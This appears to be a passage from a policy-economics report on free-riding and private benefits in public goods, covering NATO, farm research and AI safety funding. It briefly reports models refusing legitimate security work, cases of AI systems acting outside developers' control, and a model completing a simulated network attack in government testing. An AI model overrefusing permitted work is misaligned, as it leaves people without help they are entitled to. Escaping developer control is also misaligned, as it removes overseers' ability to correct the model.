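If an actor loses 10 units of income and gains 10 units of spillin, it contributes exactly 10 less in the pure model. With joint products it contributes only 8 less, because contributing less also reduces its private benefit.

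With enough years of data, a researcher can estimate how the total depends on the price, full income and the spillin. The pure model fits if the spillin has no effect of its own once full income is in the equation, and is wrong if it does. The researcher can run this test without guessing what the private benefit is.

But the test cannot identify the benefit either. A government that simply enjoys giving also cares about its own contribution, so this warm glow would produce the same result as contracts or trained staff. And if every ally buys more weapons because the Soviet Union does, their spending will rise together, and an equation that leaves out Soviet spending may wrongly attribute this to joint products.

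### Ten allies and a change of doctrine

*Nash-Cournot or Lindahl Behavior?* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1990) compared the two models using data on ten NATO allies from 1956 to 1987. The joint-product model did better for all ten.

Sandler and Murdoch also tested how the allies made their decisions. Under Nash-Cournot behaviour, which Olson and Zeckhauser assumed, each ally takes the others' spending as given. Under Lindahl behaviour, each ally's share of the cost matches its share of the benefit from the last unit of defence, and the alliance gets the amount of defence that is best for the group. They found no evidence of Lindahl behaviour. Private benefits may have made allies spend more, but there is no sign that they led to efficient cooperation.

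The evidence for Nash-Cournot behaviour was mixed. The article's abstract reports support for it in five of the ten allies, while Sandler and Hartley's 2001 survey gives the number as nine. The comparison between the two models assumes Nash-Cournot behaviour, so its result is less reliable for an ally that behaves differently.

Researchers could better answer the circularity objection by finding a change in private benefits that they can date without looking at budgets. NATO's adoption of flexible response in 1967 was such a change, because it gave each ally more use for its own conventional troops. The joint-product model predicts that the link between an ally's size and its burden weakened afterward.

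The link between an ally's size and its burden did weaken. According to Plümper and Neumayer, a 1980 study by Sandler and John Forbes found that the rank correlation between the two fell from 0.319 in 1960 to 0.099 in 1975, and was no longer statistically significant after 1967. In a 1994 study, John Oneal and Paul Diehl controlled for other influences, such as Soviet spending and recent military disputes. The estimated effect of size fell from 0.21 before 1968 to 0.05 afterwards, but remained statistically significant. Neither study found that small allies had begun to carry the larger burden.

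Murdoch and Sandler's 1984 article *Complementarity, Free Riding, and the Military Expenditures of NATO Allies* found that allies without nuclear weapons tended to spend more when the nuclear powers did. It also found that after 1974, the allies other than the United States became more likely to raise their spending together. The joint-product model predicts this when the public and private outputs are strong complements. However, 1974 is seven years after the change of doctrine. Armies take time to build, but other things could also have changed what allies spent in those years.

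Plümper and Neumayer doubt that the type of weapon matters so much. If the United States acquires weapons that protect it better, it can defend a small ally at less risk to itself. This makes its promise of defense more credible, which gives the ally more reason to free ride. In their view, free-riding depends mainly on whether the large ally would defend the small one out of self-interest.

The model's record since the Cold War includes a failed prediction. In *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, Sandler and Shimizu found almost no evidence that rich allies carried the burden for poor ones between 1999 and 2009, and the first sign of it appeared in 2010. But the joint-product model also implies that allies' burdens should roughly match what they gain, and Sandler and Shimizu found no such match after 2002. They had only rough indicators of each ally's gains, which could explain the mismatch.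 Still, the result shows that the model makes predictions that evidence can contradict.

### Farm research

American states fund farm research, and neighbouring states can use many of the results. Khanna, Huffman and Sandler (1994), in *Agricultural Research Expenditures in the United States*, compared the two models for 48 states from 1951 to 1985, treating neighbouring states' research spending as the spillin. The great majority of states fitted the joint-product model.

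Sandler and Hartley's survey reports that crop research fitted the joint-product model, while livestock research fitted the pure public good model. The reason is probably that crops depend on soil and climate. A wheat variety bred for Kansas may do badly in Georgia, so Kansas keeps much of the benefit, but a better way of feeding chickens works in both states. This difference was predictable without budget data. The livestock result also shows that the test does not automatically favour the joint-product model.

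Economists have also measured what states gain from this research. *Rates of Return to Public Agricultural Research in 48 U.S. States* (Plastina and Fulginiti, 2009) estimates how much a larger stock of research reduced farmers' costs between 1949 and 1991. It expresses the savings as a rate of return, the interest rate at which later savings would repay the outlay. The average return was 17 percent a year counting only savings in the state that paid, and 27 percent counting savings in neighbouring states as well. Estimates vary a good deal. An earlier study cited in the paper put the two figures at 11 and 43 percent for a typical Midwestern state.

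This measurement provides the independence needed to answer the circularity objection, because it comes from farmers' costs and not from what states chose to spend. The argument is still incomplete, because Plastina and Fulginiti did not examine whether states with higher returns at home spent more on research. Their figures also raise a problem for the joint-product model. A state that cared only about its own gain should keep adding research until another dollar returned no more than the cost of borrowing it. If the return at home was still 17 percent, most states had stopped well before that point. Legislators may not have known the return, or may have given little weight to savings that were years away.

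Of these cases, farm research is the closest parallel to AI safety research. In both, governments pay for knowledge that others can copy, and some of that knowledge is more useful at home than abroad. If Singapore tests how a chatbot answers medical questions in Malay and Tamil, much of the benefit stays in the region, as with a crop variety suited to local soil. A general method for detecting deception by AI models is more like the livestock research, because it would be just as useful in Canada. If governments behave as American states did, private benefits will lead small countries to fund local testing but give them little reason to fund general methods.

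The comparison is limited because American states are not military rivals and the federal government also pays for farm research. Also, every state has farmers who can ask for research on their own problems, while many countries have no developer of advanced AI.

### Free-riding that does not depend on size

*Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* says that more than twenty years after Olson and Zeckhauser's article, it was still unclear what it meant to call America's allies free riders. Plümper and Neumayer gave the claim an exact meaning. They looked at the growth of military spending rather than its level, because a country's long-standing interests should affect growth less.

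For each of 12 allies, they estimated how much the ally's military spending grew in response to growth in American spending, and in response to growth in Soviet spending in years when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. A response of 1 means the ally fully matched the growth. An ally counts as a free rider if its two responses add up to less than 1. The table gives rounded results for six of the allies between 1956 and 1988.

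| Ally | Response to American growth | Response to faster Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

By this definition, every ally except Portugal was a free rider, although the result for West Germany did not hold up in every version of the analysis. The size of an ally's economy made no clear difference. Britain and France, with two of the largest economies in the group, responded less than Denmark and Norway.

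Location mattered more. Among the allies other than Portugal, those that bordered the Soviet bloc by land or were separated from it by less than 150 miles of sea free-rode less (correlation −0.72). This gives the joint-product model some support, because an exposed country has more use for troops at home and distance is easy to measure on a map. But an exposed country also gains more from the alliance's shared deterrence, so the correlation cannot distinguish a private benefit from a stronger desire for the public good.

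Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge a weakness in the method. An ally that started with a tiny army and expanded it as fast as the United States expanded its own would not count as a free rider, even if it still relied on American forces for almost all its protection.

Slow growth or low spending may also have causes other than free riding. *Free riding, network effects, and burden sharing in defense cooperation networks* concludes that networks of defence agreements reduce military spending by helping countries produce security more efficiently. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride?* that if European allies seem to free ride today, it is because they agreed during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons. Canada's smaller AI safety budget could likewise be partly due to its testing partnership with Britain, which may save it from paying to repeat British work.

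### Portugal, the eastern allies and Denmark

Portugal spent heavily on defence in 1964, when it was fighting to keep Angola, but Olson and Zeckhauser did not estimate the colony's value to it. Plümper and Neumayer included a separate measure of each ally's armed conflicts, but it had no significant effect on the growth of spending, and Portugal still stood out. Plümper and Neumayer give more weight to Portugal's dictatorship as an explanation, and report that Portugal too would count as a free rider in its democratic years.

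Portugal lost a private benefit and then contributed less, but the case cannot show whether that benefit or the dictatorship had kept its spending high. The two disappeared almost together, as the dictatorship fell in 1974 and Angola became independent in 1975.

The eastern allies now spend a far larger share of their income on defence than the United States does. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) reports NATO estimates for 2026 of 5.33 percent of GDP for Lithuania, 5.11 for Estonia, 4.92 for Latvia and 4.68 for Poland. The American figure is between 3.0 and 3.5 percent. In 2014, Estonia and Poland each spent 1.9 percent, according to Buchholz and Sandler.

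There is independent evidence of a motive in this case. All four countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made that position more dangerous through no decision of their own. Pressure from larger allies does not explain their budgets well, because all four already spend well above NATO's new core defence target of 3.5 percent by 2035. Pressure is a much better explanation for the ten allies that ICDS describes as only slightly above the old target of 2 percent.

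Nearness to Russia explains only part of this spending. Finland has the longest border with Russia of any ally but is not among the nine that spend more than 3 percent, perhaps because its conscript army keeps costs down. As with the Cold War allies, the danger from Russia also raises the value of both national and shared defence. Estonia's budget is strong evidence that a small country will pay when it has a lot at stake, but weaker evidence that it pays for a private benefit.

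Denmark gave the largest share of its GDP to peacekeeping of any NATO ally in 2000, although its economy ranked 13th of 18 in size. The Netherlands, Italy and Norway were the other leading contributors. Buchholz and Sandler treat peacekeeping as a pure public good and attribute the pattern to political attitudes in some of the smaller countries. They rule out a cost advantage because they know of no evidence that some allies' soldiers were better trained for the work.

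They do not measure those attitudes separately, so their explanation is open to the same objection as one based on private benefits. An earlier opinion poll would have helped to show that Danes cared more about peacekeeping. Figures on Danish trade with the countries where the peacekeepers served could have shown whether Denmark also had something to gain.

Hillison (2009), in *New Members, New Burdens*, found that large NATO members contributed at a higher rate than small ones in military spending and in air support for NATO missions, as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts. Troop contributions to the missions depended instead on the mix of private and public benefits. A single figure for each country's effort would hide this difference. It could hide a similar difference in AI safety if small states send many experts to standards committees but pay for little research.

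### Laboratory games

In a laboratory, researchers can set the private benefit themselves instead of guessing it. In *Private Costs and Public Benefits* (2002), Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Susan Laury let subjects keep their tokens or contribute them to a group, and separately varied how much a contributed token paid its owner and how much it paid the others. Subjects tended to contribute more when their own return was higher, as the joint-product model predicts. They also contributed more when the others gained more, although a purely selfish subject would have kept every token.

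Unequal incomes can produce overcontribution without any difference in private benefits. In *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Voluntary Provision of Linear Public Goods* (2006), Edward Buckley and Rachel Croson report that poorer subjects gave about as much as richer ones, and therefore a larger share of their income. One possible reason is that people see equal amounts as fair. If governments think similarly, a small state might set up an institute of about the usual size just because other countries have one, and so give a larger share of its income than they do.

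*Brothers in Arms* (2010) describes an experiment closer to an alliance, in which groups of subjects fought an outside enemy. The subjects free-rode far less than theory predicts, even when they could not communicate and did not play together again. This solidarity could fade quickly once the enemy was gone. AI safety may not inspire the same loyalty, since governments disagree about how serious the danger is and some see one another as the threat.

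These experiments show that private returns can raise contributions, which is widely accepted. They provide little evidence of how large the effect is for governments, whose officials spend public money and answer to voters.

### What a test on AI safety would need

To run the full-income test on AI safety, researchers would need each government's spending over many years, the price of comparable work in each country, and the spillin each country received. Sandler and Murdoch had data on ten allies over 32 years, or 320 yearly observations if none were missing. Khanna and colleagues had 48 states over 35 years, or 1,680 observations. The five AI safety institutes with known budgets have existed for about three years at most, which gives at most 15 observations. For Canada, Australia and Singapore, some of these would be averages of a multi-year budget, which can't show how spending responded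 to changes from year to year.

Fifteen observations, three years for each of five countries, are too few to estimate a separate equation for each country. Each equation would have four unknowns, a constant and the coefficients on price, full income and spillins, and three years of data are too few even to calculate them. Pooling the countries would help only if all five responded in the same way, which is close to assuming that their private benefits are equal.

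Spillins would be hard to measure too. The American centre no longer publishes its research, so a dollar it spends may be worth less to Britain than before. The test also assumes that contributions can be added together, which is wrong for work where only the best effort counts.

A single event might provide evidence sooner, such as Congress granting the requested increase in the American centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The extra $17 million is so small relative to British GDP that it would hardly change Britain's full income. If the extra American work were a perfect substitute for British work, the pure public good model predicts that Britain would cut its own spending by almost the same amount, about £13 million, which is more than a fifth of the £60 million a year planned for its institute. A much smaller cut, or an increase, would count against the pure model.

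Even then, researchers would have to know why Congress acted. If it paid more because AI had become more dangerous, Britain might increase its budget for the same reason. An increase from an unrelated bargain over the federal budget would be a better test. Researchers would also need a record of Britain's private benefits, such as its access to unreleased models, from before the increase, so that they could not choose an explanation to fit the result. Britain's response could also be slow to appear, because the government has already planned the institute's budget up to 2029/30.

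## Market trust: do customers reward safety?

To test the joint-product model on AI, researchers would have to measure an actor's private benefit separately from its spending. For companies, sales are an obvious benefit to measure. People who think safety is profitable argue that businesses and governments will not give important work to a system they distrust, so a small company with a good safety record can win contracts over larger rivals. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI.

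Anthropic looks like the best example of a company whose customers reward safety. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Growth alone cannot show whether customers chose Anthropic for its safety record or because its product suited them.

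### How the cost of accidents pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or a regulator fines it. In the basic model, the developer bears none of these losses directly.

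The developer first chooses how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell. Its cost per sale is

*a* + *b*/*N*^*β*,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive the remaining accidents are, and *β* measures how quickly training reduces them. (These letters have new meanings here.) *N* is the amount of useful safety data, which combines what the agency collects itself with the developer's contribution. An agency that collects any data of its own stops when

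*N* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)),

where *λ* is the cost of one more training example and *A* is the profit the agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others. The industry as a whole gains nothing from that shift, but each agency counts it as a gain. With *m* agencies, *A* therefore exceeds the value that would maximise the industry's profit by a factor of

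1 + *γ*(*m* − 1)/(2 − *γ*),

where *γ* runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. With five agencies, a *γ* of 0.5 and a *β* of 1, each agency aims for 53 percent more safety data than would be best for the industry's profit. That is still about 3 percent less than would be best if travellers' gains from the service also counted, and Tsoy's measure of those gains leaves out the harm that accidents do to them.

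The developer has the opposite problem, because its training helps every agency but it recovers only part of the gain through fees. Suppose it charges flat fees, has the same bargaining power as each agency, and each agency still adds some training of its own. If the developer's data lose value when agencies apply them to their own tasks (an exponent of 0.5 in Tsoy's model), it collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit. The agencies would together pay for more, but each bargains alone. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the developer might help.

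In the model, small application firms have a strong commercial reason to prevent mistakes that cost them money. Whether they do more than larger firms relative to their sales depends on the developer. Tsoy assumes all agencies are identical, so the nearest comparison is between firms in a small market and firms in a large one. If *β* is 1, a firm in a market four times as large wants only twice as much safety data, because the same data make every sale safer. The numbers of training examples in the table are invented.

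| | Small market | Market four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Total a firm wants | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Collects itself if the developer's training is worth 3,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Collects itself if the developer's training is worth 8,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The firm in the small market collects more relative to its sales when the developer does little, but the firm in the large market collects relatively more once the developer supplies over two-thirds of what the small-market firm wants. The developer's training is spillin for both firms, and it replaces a larger part of the small-market firm's effort.

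Model developers have a weaker reason to invest. Tsoy's analysis covers only their work against common, less serious errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

### What consumers say they would pay for

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each user made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied in price and in how they handled conversations. Zou, who works at the company Profound, compared how much each feature affected people's choices with how much a one-dollar change in price did.

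| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reviews the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in the answers | $6.46 |
| No use of the conversations to train the model | $2.97 |

These amounts may overstate what people would really spend. Only 18 percent of the users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and price was the main reason for 38 percent of the choices. None of the features protected against misuse or catastrophe. The most valuable one may even conflict with such protection, because a developer trying to catch someone planning an attack may need staff to read suspicious conversations.

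People will also pay to keep their data from leaking. In an experiment from *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label that guaranteed no leak would occur. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who chose to use the personalised AI bid above it. But the label removed the risk completely, which few real certificates can do.

Trust in AI seems to affect whether people will pay for it more than it affects the amount they will pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that a one-unit rise in trust was associated with 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. If half the people at one level of trust were willing to pay, 60 percent would be willing at one unit higher. Among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly associated with the amount. These results are correlational, and people who find AI useful may be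 more inclined both to trust it and to pay for it.

Zou's survey also shows that a more trusted assistant can have a much smaller market share. Of the 592 users who ranked both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, 59 percent trusted Claude more. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58 percent of all users, and Claude of only 7 percent. A slightly larger share of Claude's users paid for it, 34 percent compared with 32 percent for ChatGPT. Any advantage Claude gains from trust has not been enough to overcome ChatGPT's much wider reach.

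### A safety rule that customers rejected

Many business customers had agreements under which Anthropic kept no record of their conversations with its models. Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, on June 9, 2026. It would instead keep prompts and answers for 30 days as part of its safety work, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

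*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to business customers who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". The adviser spoke anonymously because their company works closely with Anthropic. OpenAI saw a chance to win these customers and reminded them in August that it could serve them without keeping their data.

Twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced a replacement. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls but still detects misuse. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention. On November 23, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business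 customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

Mowshowitz gives the retention rule as one reason Anthropic's growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter. Some of its models were also unpopular, and OpenAI had an impressive new one, so the slowdown does not measure how many sales Anthropic lost because of the rule. Anthropic's quick change of course is better evidence that the company thought the rule was reducing its sales.

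The rule offered customers some benefit in return, because some attackers had used stolen customer credentials, which Anthropic says are hard to detect without monitoring. But much of the benefit would go to people attackers might target with the model, while customers bore all of the loss of privacy. The replacement suggests that a developer can sometimes satisfy customers without giving up a safeguard, if it is willing to pay for a better design.

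Safeguards can also annoy customers by refusing legitimate work. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that increasingly restrictive models slow security teams' response to attacks. Bianco wrote this for Cisco, which sells security products, but it is easy to see how refusals hurt customers. An analyst who asks a model to examine malware doesn't benefit from its refusal to help criminals if it refuses the analyst's request too.

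### A government that wanted fewer limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using Claude for autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company refused. On March 6, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump also said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

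The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on two separate legal grounds. In August, a California judge found one designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorised national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon wanted a supplier that would do what it asked, and Anthropic's limits made the company less trustworthy in that sense.

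At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in the contract's $200 million value in a little over a day. A company with yearly sales of $200 million would have risked a full year's revenue by taking the same position. The dispute may have cost Anthropic much more than the contract, because other agencies stopped buying and defence contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. It may also have attracted customers who admired the refusal. Total revenue does not show whether Anthropic gained or lost overall.

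### What investors heard

Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. Customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic also warned that AI could pose existential risks to humanity, and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning in a filing does not mean the company thinks the event is likely.

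Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is not surprising, because a share prospectus exists to inform investors. But the filing does show which costs a company has to disclose to them. Harm to outsiders matters to investors mainly if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost sales.

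Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety while still presenting itself as a company with a great mission. That would make sense if its managers expected investors to like this reputation more than the sacrifices.

Investors do not seem to have required strict commitments either. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an outside grade of Anthropic fell to 1.7 in October 2025, and the company's value then rose by more than $900 billion. In February 2026, Anthropic both dropped its commitment to pause development and raised $30 billion. Investors were buying a share of fast-growing revenue, so they may have disliked these changes, but not enough to stay away.

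### Harm that customers do not see

Bengio and colleagues treat unreliable performance and loss of control as separate risks. A model that always books the right flight could still help someone build a weapon. Customers have good reason to pay for reliability and data security, because they are harmed when a chatbot misleads a client or reveals a trade secret. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

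Customers can also learn about reliability from experience. A firm that holds 10,000 conversations through a chatbot will see about 200 errors if the error rate is 2 percent and about 100 if it is 1 percent. But if one developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe and a more careful developer has half that chance, their chances of causing none in ten years are about 90 and 95 percent. Customers would struggle to tell the two apart by their results, so they would have to rely on audits, published policies or reputation.

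Even a customer who knew the exact risks would have little reason to pay more for safety. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected damage worldwide, of which one bank would suffer 0.01 percent, or $1 million. The bank gets the same protection whether it or other customers pay for the safeguard, so customers can free-ride on one another. If the bank supplies a thousandth of the developer's revenue, its choice of supplier will also hardly affect whether the developer builds the safeguard.

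A national government has more reason than a bank to demand such a safeguard, because its citizens would bear a much larger share of the damage than the bank would. It can also place orders large enough to influence a developer. But the officials who buy AI for one department may care mainly about that department's work, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly concludes that markets discipline companies better over small risks and accidents involving their own products than over catastrophes that harm outsiders. Its author works for an AI insurance company, which could benefit from the insurance mandate the article recommends. But the distinction doesn't depend on that recommendation, because it follows from who bears the harm.

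### One reputation for the whole industry

After a serious accident, customers may not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares this danger to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. A similar AI accident could damage the reputation of every developer, including those that had no part in it.

After an accident, a careful company could still gain if customers switched to it from the company responsible. Suppose a developer with yearly sales of $10 billion has an accident and loses half of those sales to its rivals. A careful company with sales of $1 billion attracts a tenth of the lost business, worth $500 million. It comes out ahead only if its own frightened customers cut their purchases by less than half. Its safety record is a private benefit to the extent that customers switch, while public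 confidence in AI is a public good within the industry.

Forlini reports that several recent cases of AI systems acting outside their developers' control have made companies more worried about their data. Some companies are now looking at models they can run on their own equipment, which would make them less dependent on both OpenAI and Anthropic. But this evidence comes mostly from interviews, some of them with people who sell security advice or AI products.

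Talking about safety may reduce general confidence. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that airlines found voicing a fear about themselves worse than saying nothing. An AI company that advertises its protection against disaster may likewise remind customers that disasters are possible. Competitors would suffer part of the resulting loss of confidence, so a single company might advertise its safety more than is good for the industry.

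When customers lose trust in the whole industry, large developers have more sales to lose than small ones, as in any disaster the industry shares. This shared part of trust therefore supports the exploitation prediction.

### Does trust favour small companies?

Under the joint-product model, a private benefit can reverse the pattern only if it goes to the contributor alone, grows with real safety work, and is worth more to small actors relative to their size. Trust in a company's reliability meets the first two conditions fairly well, because customers can often see which supplier made fewer mistakes. Trust that a company is protecting against catastrophe meets them poorly, because customers cannot easily check that work and have little reason to pay for it.

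The remaining condition is harder for trust to meet because the value of trust usually grows in proportion to sales, which gives small companies no relative advantage. Small companies may also have less to lose from a very large accident. A company worth $50 million loses at most $50 million even if it causes $1 billion of damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the first $50 million.

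An unknown company has more room to improve its reputation. In Zou's survey, 54 percent of people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 60 percent for Google's Gemini. Only 41 percent of non-users ranked Claude that highly, but 76 percent of its users did. Using Claude may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to choose it. If experience is the cause, a small company has to persuade customers to try its product before its record can help it much.

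A safety certificate might help a small company get a first trial. In this invented example, a certificate costs $200,000 and each company keeps half of any extra sales as profit.

| Yearly sales | Rise in sales from the certificate | Extra profit | Cost as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 10% | $100,000 | 10% |
| $6 million | 10% | $300,000 | 3.3% |
| $600 million | 1% | $3 million | 0.03% |

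The smallest company does not buy the certificate, because it would lose money. The other two buy it, and the one with $6 million in sales spends a share of its income 100 times as large as the biggest company's. A small company may therefore overcontribute if it is large enough to afford the certificate and still unknown enough to need it. The public's gain depends on what the certifier checks. A certificate for data security could win the company many customers without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

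## Skilled staff and early access to unreleased models

A company with a reputation for careful work may find it easier to hire, and a government that employs good testers may get to study models before they are released to the public. These benefits can reinforce each other, because experts want to work where they can examine the strongest models, and developers are more willing to open their models to experts. Britain's AI Security Institute has had both benefits. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, the institute hired leading researchers from Google DeepMind and other laboratories, which helped it win companies' trust. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since shared models with it before deployment.

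### Working for less

People accept lower pay for work they value, and economists call the difference a compensating differential. The classic measurement for researchers is in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004), which looks at firms that let their scientists pursue and publish their own research. Scientists who enjoy this research should accept less pay to do it. But allowing it may also give a firm earlier access to discoveries it can sell, and the firm may share the profit with its staff, which would raise their pay.

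Comparing salaries across firms can hide the discount, because firms that allow publishing may attract better scientists. Suppose a star could earn £100,000 at a firm that allows publishing or £110,000 at one that does not, while an average scientist could earn £70,000 or £80,000. If only the star chooses to publish, their salaries are £100,000 and £80,000. Publishing then seems to raise pay by £20,000, although it would cost either of them £10,000. Stern avoided this problem by comparing offers made to the same scientist. Among biologists finishing their postdoctoral training, offers with more scientific freedom paid less.

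Stern's biologists valued scientific freedom, so the amount of pay they gave up for it is weak evidence about AI safety. But the same mechanism could favour small employers. Suppose 1,000 specialists could each earn £400,000 a year in industry. To work on safety for a public body, 50 of them would give up as much as £240,000 a year, another 150 would give up as much as £160,000, and another 300 would give up as much as £40,000. The body pays all its staff the same.

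| Staff the body needs | Salary it must offer | Saving on industry pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | £160,000 | 60% |
| 200 | £240,000 | 40% |
| 500 | £360,000 | 10% |

A small body can fill its posts with the most committed people, while a large one has to raise pay to attract less committed people too. This advantage shrinks if several small bodies compete for the same 50 people.

Safety staff provide a private benefit through the work they do besides safety. A company gains if engineers who join because of its safety work also improve its products, and a government gains if its testers also advise the army or help local firms. Being able to hire safety researchers for less money is a cost advantage rather than a private benefit.

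### Hiring and keeping staff at AI companies

Anthropic did well in the competition for staff in 2025. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of recent recruits for two years, compared with 78 percent for Google DeepMind, 67 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI.

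These four companies also took the first four places in the 2026 AI Safety Index, in nearly the same order. The rank correlation between retention and safety is 0.8, but with only four companies, chance would produce a correlation that high one time in six. Staff may also have stayed at Anthropic because their shares were rising in value, or because they liked its products or the freedom it gave researchers.

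Some researchers have given safety as a reason for moving. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. He complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Anthropic has lost such people too, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards and left in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions. People who resign over principle are more likely to explain themselves in public than people who leave for money, so these cases can't show how common the motive is.

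The benefit of attracting skilled staff seems to depend on real safety work. A company can attract researchers with a promise, but they will soon notice if the safety team gets too little computing power or if managers ignore its findings. Customers cannot easily check this.

### A state institute as an employer

By 2024, the AI Security Institute had Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal as research directors and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. Irving had worked at Google DeepMind, Leung had worked at OpenAI, and Summerfield and Gal were professors at Oxford. In 2025, the institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but far below what leading laboratories pay experienced researchers once shares are included. The institute still grew to around 200 staff, many of whom could probably have earned more elsewhere.

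How much Britain gains from the institute's skilled staff depends on where they came from. A researcher who moves from San Francisco adds to both the government's expertise and the country's supply of experts, while one who moves from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, adds only to the government's expertise.

The benefit to Britain also depends on where researchers go when they leave. The institute does not appear to publish figures on how long its researchers stay. If they stayed three years on average, about 67 of the 200 would leave each year. Britain would keep much of the benefit if most joined British companies or universities, but if most moved to California, British taxpayers would be training staff for American laboratories. Even then, a former colleague inside a laboratory might make it easier for the institute to work with it.

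Skilled staff are a private benefit only while they stay, and a country can keep them longer than a single employer can. The benefit grows with the amount of real safety work done. The supply of committed people favours small employers, and the benefit is probably strongest for small companies, whose safety researchers work beside the people who build the product. For a government, much of the gain is that safety work costs less.

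### Who tested the strongest models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Canada, Japan and Singapore all had institutes by then, so having one was not enough to get early access to the model.

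The institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack. The model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute had less regular access to later models.

| Body | Model | Access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | Tested it in April |
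| British AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before its public release |
| British AI Security Institute | Mythos 5.1 | None before its launch on September 1 |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 | Started testing in September, after months of talks |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Mythos Preview | None |

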